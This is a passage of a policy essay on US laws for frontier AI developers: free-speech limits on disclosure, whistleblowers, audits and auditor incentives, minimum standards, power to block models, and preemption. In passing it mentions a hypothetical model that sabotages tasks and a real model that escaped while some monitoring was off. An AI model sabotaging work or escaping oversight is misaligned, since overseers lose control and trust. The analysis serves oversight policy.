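Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act on free speech grounds yet. Complying costs developers little, and a suit would embarrass Anthropic and OpenAI because both have called for laws of this kind. A developer could still raise the First Amendment as a defence the first time a state sues it for breaking one of these laws.

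### When can a state punish a misleading statement?

The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech. It gives more protection to false statements in public debate, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. A developer accused of misleading the public will therefore want to show that its statement wasn't commercial.

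*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is California's leading case on the distinction. In the 1990s critics accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of underpaying and mistreating workers. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that some of Nike's factual claims were false. Nike said it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation.

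The California Supreme Court let the case proceed by four votes to three. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, and it was addressing buyers and people who might influence them, such as reporters. It made factual claims about its own operations that could help its sales. Nike's opinions on globalisation remained fully protected, but putting them in the same letter as any false claims about wages didn't protect those claims.

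The dissenting judges thought this put Nike at a disadvantage against its critics, because Nike could be liable for an honest mistake while they had much more protection. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike settled. *Kasky* therefore binds California's courts, but federal courts may define commercial speech differently. *Kasky* helps Bonta if his suit against OpenAI stays in state court, because OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes and monitoring were factual claims about its own operations. He would still have to show that the assurances were meant to promote OpenAI's products.

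Suppose Elm's scientists publish a paper estimating that its model sabotages one task in 10,000. They are addressing other researchers, so a court would probably treat the paper as protected science even if the estimate is wrong. If Elm's sales staff then send the paper to a bank as proof that the model is safe, they are using the figure to sell a product.

An essay by Elm's chief executive on whether AI will end disease or humanity is also protected, as are her proposals for new laws. But the essay might also say, "We never release a model until outside biologists have tested it," and Elm might link to it from its sales page. Under *Kasky*, Elm could be liable if the claim about testing is false and helps to promote its products. Elm would argue that she was trying to persuade voters, but the link would weaken that argument.

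SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to commercial speech, so a court might refuse to apply it to an essay or legislative testimony. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes the ban easier to defend, because it spares honest mistakes in public debate.

### Safer drafting

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect those facts to a product where possible, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A law could require Elm to disclose whether it tests each model's ability to help someone make biological weapons, who does the testing, and what result would delay a release. Requiring Elm to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe would be riskier.

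Letting companies use their own words also helps a safety plan requirement survive a free speech challenge. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) argues that California's warning law for social media is probably unconstitutional because it makes platforms deliver the government's subjective warnings about their supposed dangers. SB 53 requires companies to cover certain topics but lets them decide what to say about them. New York's new office will have to be careful not to dictate a message when it decides how much detail a plan needs. Requiring companies to state how many hours outside testers had with a model is legally safer than requiring them to rank threats in the state's order.

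Legislators should also collect evidence before they pass the law. California defended its climate laws partly as a way to prevent misleading speech, but the Ninth Circuit found no proof that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. For safety plans, a legislature could document specific false claims by developers. Matching the emissions studies would be harder, because nobody has measured how much requiring developers to publish safety plans reduces risk.

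The legally safest plan would leave out how dangerous the developer thinks its model is, which is what many readers most want to know. A state could instead ask Elm for its existing risk assessment. Elm would cite *X Corp.*, where the court held that an opinion doesn't become commercial speech when a company writes it into a policy.

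## What would have to be added to disclosure, and would it need a regulator?

Published plans leave out much of what people most want to know about how dangerous a model is, and free speech law limits how far a state can make developers disclose it. Legislators have considered five additions: whistleblower protection, confidential reports to government, independent audits, minimum safety standards and a power to block a model. Each would require officials to know or decide more than the one before it.

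Members of Congress combined these in different ways in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on catastrophic risk. Senators have negotiated over another bill, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own.

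### Employees and confidential reports

Whistleblower protection helps expose false claims that outsiders can't check. It needs only an official to receive the employee's report and a court to hear her case if the company punishes her. Legislators must still decide which reports to protect. Suppose an engineer at Elm finds that its model sabotages one task in 50, and Elm has broken no law. Bullock points out that the June draft covered only reports of violations of federal law, so it would not have protected her. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which also covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix the gap, but the FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers.

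Confidential reports cover facts that a company can't safely publish. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer that blacked out part of a published document would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also normally report every three months on the risks of using their models internally. Losing control of a frontier model would count as a reportable incident even if it hurt nobody. The bill would therefore probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover. But a developer's 72 hours to report would start only once it had good reason to believe an incident had happened, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

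Officials also need staff who can understand the disclosures they receive. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the June draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue violations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). That draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that develops tests for advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act authorises no comparable sum.

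### What an auditor would check

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its plan, and an adequacy audit judges whether the plan was good enough. If Elm's only test for biological risk is an easy quiz, a compliance auditor would confirm that Elm gave its model the quiz, while an adequacy auditor would tell Elm to find a better test.

Illinois requires only compliance audits. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit of any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Elm meets both thresholds. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need continuing adequacy audits by an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence. The organization would report at least every six months, and its audits would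 cover models that the company uses only internally.

The bill requires these auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's medical research will save 1,000 lives, and one auditor thinks it has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so the model passes. Another auditor puts the chance at one in 500, so the expected loss is 2,000 lives and the model fails. No existing test could show which auditor was right. Even with perfect forecasts, a private auditor would still be deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for better medicine.

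### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose a strict auditor would find a serious fault at Elm one year in two, and each fault would delay a release by a month and cost Elm $40 million, for an average of $20 million a year. A lenient auditor would find a fault one year in ten, for an average of $4 million a year. If both charge $2 million, Elm saves $16 million a year by hiring the lenient one, and it would still save $14 million if the strict one worked for free.

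Bullock expects competition to push auditors in this direction under Illinois's law, until only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit deters companies from hiring an auditor that will approve anything. Fathom is more hopeful about competition and welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. But Elm is the customer in this market, and it gains more from leniency than from a clever test, though competition may well produce cheaper audits and cleverer tests.

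Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. To correct this, researchers ran an experiment in which, for some factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported more truthfully and that the factories then polluted less.

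Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would probably work better for compliance audits than for adequacy audits, because nobody can recheck a judgment about catastrophic risk by taking a measurement. Developers would also object to showing their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. The FRONTIER Act includes neither measure.

### Who licenses the auditor?

The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing auditors instead. To get a licence, an auditor would have to show the Under Secretary that its methods were adequate and that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. An auditor that was lenient with one client would therefore risk its whole business. Each adequacy report would also go to the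 government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep it from the government.

The threat might be weak in practice. If only two or three auditors held licences, revoking one could leave developers with nobody to hire. The bill would also shield licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. And no clause makes a developer carry out its auditor's recommendations. The developer must say what it will do, and the auditor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. (The Under Secretary might be able to require more by regulation.)

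Anthropic's draft has no licences. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

### What access would the auditor get?

A strict auditor can still miss a danger if the company doesn't let her see it. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what a developer will allow voluntarily. METR took no fee, so it avoided the most obvious pressure to be lenient, but it still depended on Anthropic's goodwill for future access. Anthropic could also refuse METR's requests and redact the published report.

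Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor would have a right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. The company could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the auditor would have to report any material limit on access. A federal or state attorney general who thought too much of the published report was redacted could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

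Developers have some reason to worry about audits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. A leak could also harm the public, since an auditor's files might show how to get past a company's safeguards.

### California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating expert auditors. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. Developers get a modest benefit from using recognised standards, because if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed those standards counts as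 relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law gives a smaller job to an existing agency.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell the audits it covers without joining a public register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it. Legislators narrowed this to a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could approve Elm's work in the hope of joining Elm afterwards. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of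 the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

### Minimum standards

The main problem disclosure leaves unsolved is that a company can publish a truthful but weak plan, and the most direct remedy is a minimum standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans and would review them every year. These could make xAI explain its practices more fully, but it is less clear that officials could order Elm to lower its danger threshold. The sponsors call the rulemaking power "narrow" in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and most of the required topics concern how a company identifies and manages risk.

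Officials could raise the spending and computing thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers, but they couldn't lower them. If cheaper training let a small company build a dangerous model, only Congress could bring that company under the stricter rules.

People who favour light enforcement, including Ball, doubt that anyone can write good standards yet. METR's difficulty in judging Anthropic's risks gives this view some support. A regulator may also lack interest in the job. Bullock wants federal oversight but concedes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

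Bullock answers that expertise takes years to build. He thinks AI could pose extremely serious security risks within ten years, possibly within two, and that a federal agency must therefore start hiring and writing rules before it knows exactly what it will need to require. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, says that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a system "that can evolve in time".

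The incidents of 2026 only partly support this view. OpenAI admitted it had not been running some of its monitoring on the model that escaped. An inspector could have discovered this without any agreed measure of acceptable risk. That is a strong reason to give outsiders access to a company's systems, but a weaker one to let officials decide how safe a model must be.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would have CAISI develop shared methods for testing models and leave licensing auditors and enforcing the law to other officials.

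### Blocking a model

The federal government has already forced a company to withdraw a model without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice made the company withdraw it from everyone. Bullock takes no position on whether the order was wise but objects that Anthropic had no due process.

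The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to prison.

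A power like this could have helped in September, when OpenAI paused training its most capable models and resumed before California's attorney general could get the evidence he wanted. But mistakes would be expensive. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims, so Elm could lose a month of sales, worth about $40 million, before a judge considered its case. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that could include a danger that has been present for years, so requiring the risk to be "imminent" might not limit the Secretary's power much.

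The bill would, however, protect developers in another way, by forbidding any federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another improvised order like the one in June, unless officials gave a different reason for it.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order. A company that has been subject to a sudden government order has good reason to want a judge involved, but in an emergency the model would stay in use while lawyers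 argued the case. In June, Anthropic itself had set out options that would let an agency block releases.

The Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, which SB 1047's successors had mostly dropped. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that companies could challenge a block in federal court and that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

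### Where the federal proposals stand

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, as reported | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | CAISI licenses them | Yearly compliance audit; licensed adequacy auditors for the largest developers | Negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Power to block | None among the safety provisions Bullock lists | Secretary of Commerce | Government, subject to court challenge | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
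| Enforcers | CAISI; federal and state governments can sue | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in | Not settled | Commerce Department |
| State laws it would override | Those "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | State AI laws | Frontier AI laws; states also couldn't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
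| Status | Discussion draft | In House committees since 23 July | Talks stalled by late September | Leaked on 16 October |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill, H.R. 9925, since its referral to two committees. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who lead the Senate talks, ruled out any committee action before the November election. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

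The FRONTIER Act gives the FTC no role. The Act's fines could be much larger than those in the state laws, because each day of a continuing breach would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. If a court treated Elm's skipped biological test as a continuing breach, four months of fines could equal the $120 million that Elm gained by skipping it.

### The argument over state laws

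Opponents of preemption say the states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Supporters reply that developers need one set of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), which reviews a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that any federal law must replace it.

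Bullock would accept federal rules on disclosure, audits and incidents that replaced only the matching state rules. He thought the June draft went further, because courts had no precedent for the phrase "specifically regulating". The FRONTIER Act is closer to what he wanted. It lists three subjects, and its sponsors say it targets laws like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's new audit laws might survive, since they mainly regulate auditors.

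The trade would still weaken the rules on misleading statements. SB 53 covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes it. The FRONTIER Act penalises false statements only in certain documents, such as model reports (if the statement is knowingly false) and filings with the Under Secretary. It wouldn't cover a lie that Elm's chief executive told a journalist. A state could still sue over that lie under general consumer protection laws, but it would probably have to prove its case without SB 53.

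Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That might prevent a California judge from granting some of the orders that Public Citizen and the other nonprofits want. Calvin thinks it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. Congress would have to pass those proposals too, because under the leaked draft neither the Commerce Department nor the states could have tightened the rules.
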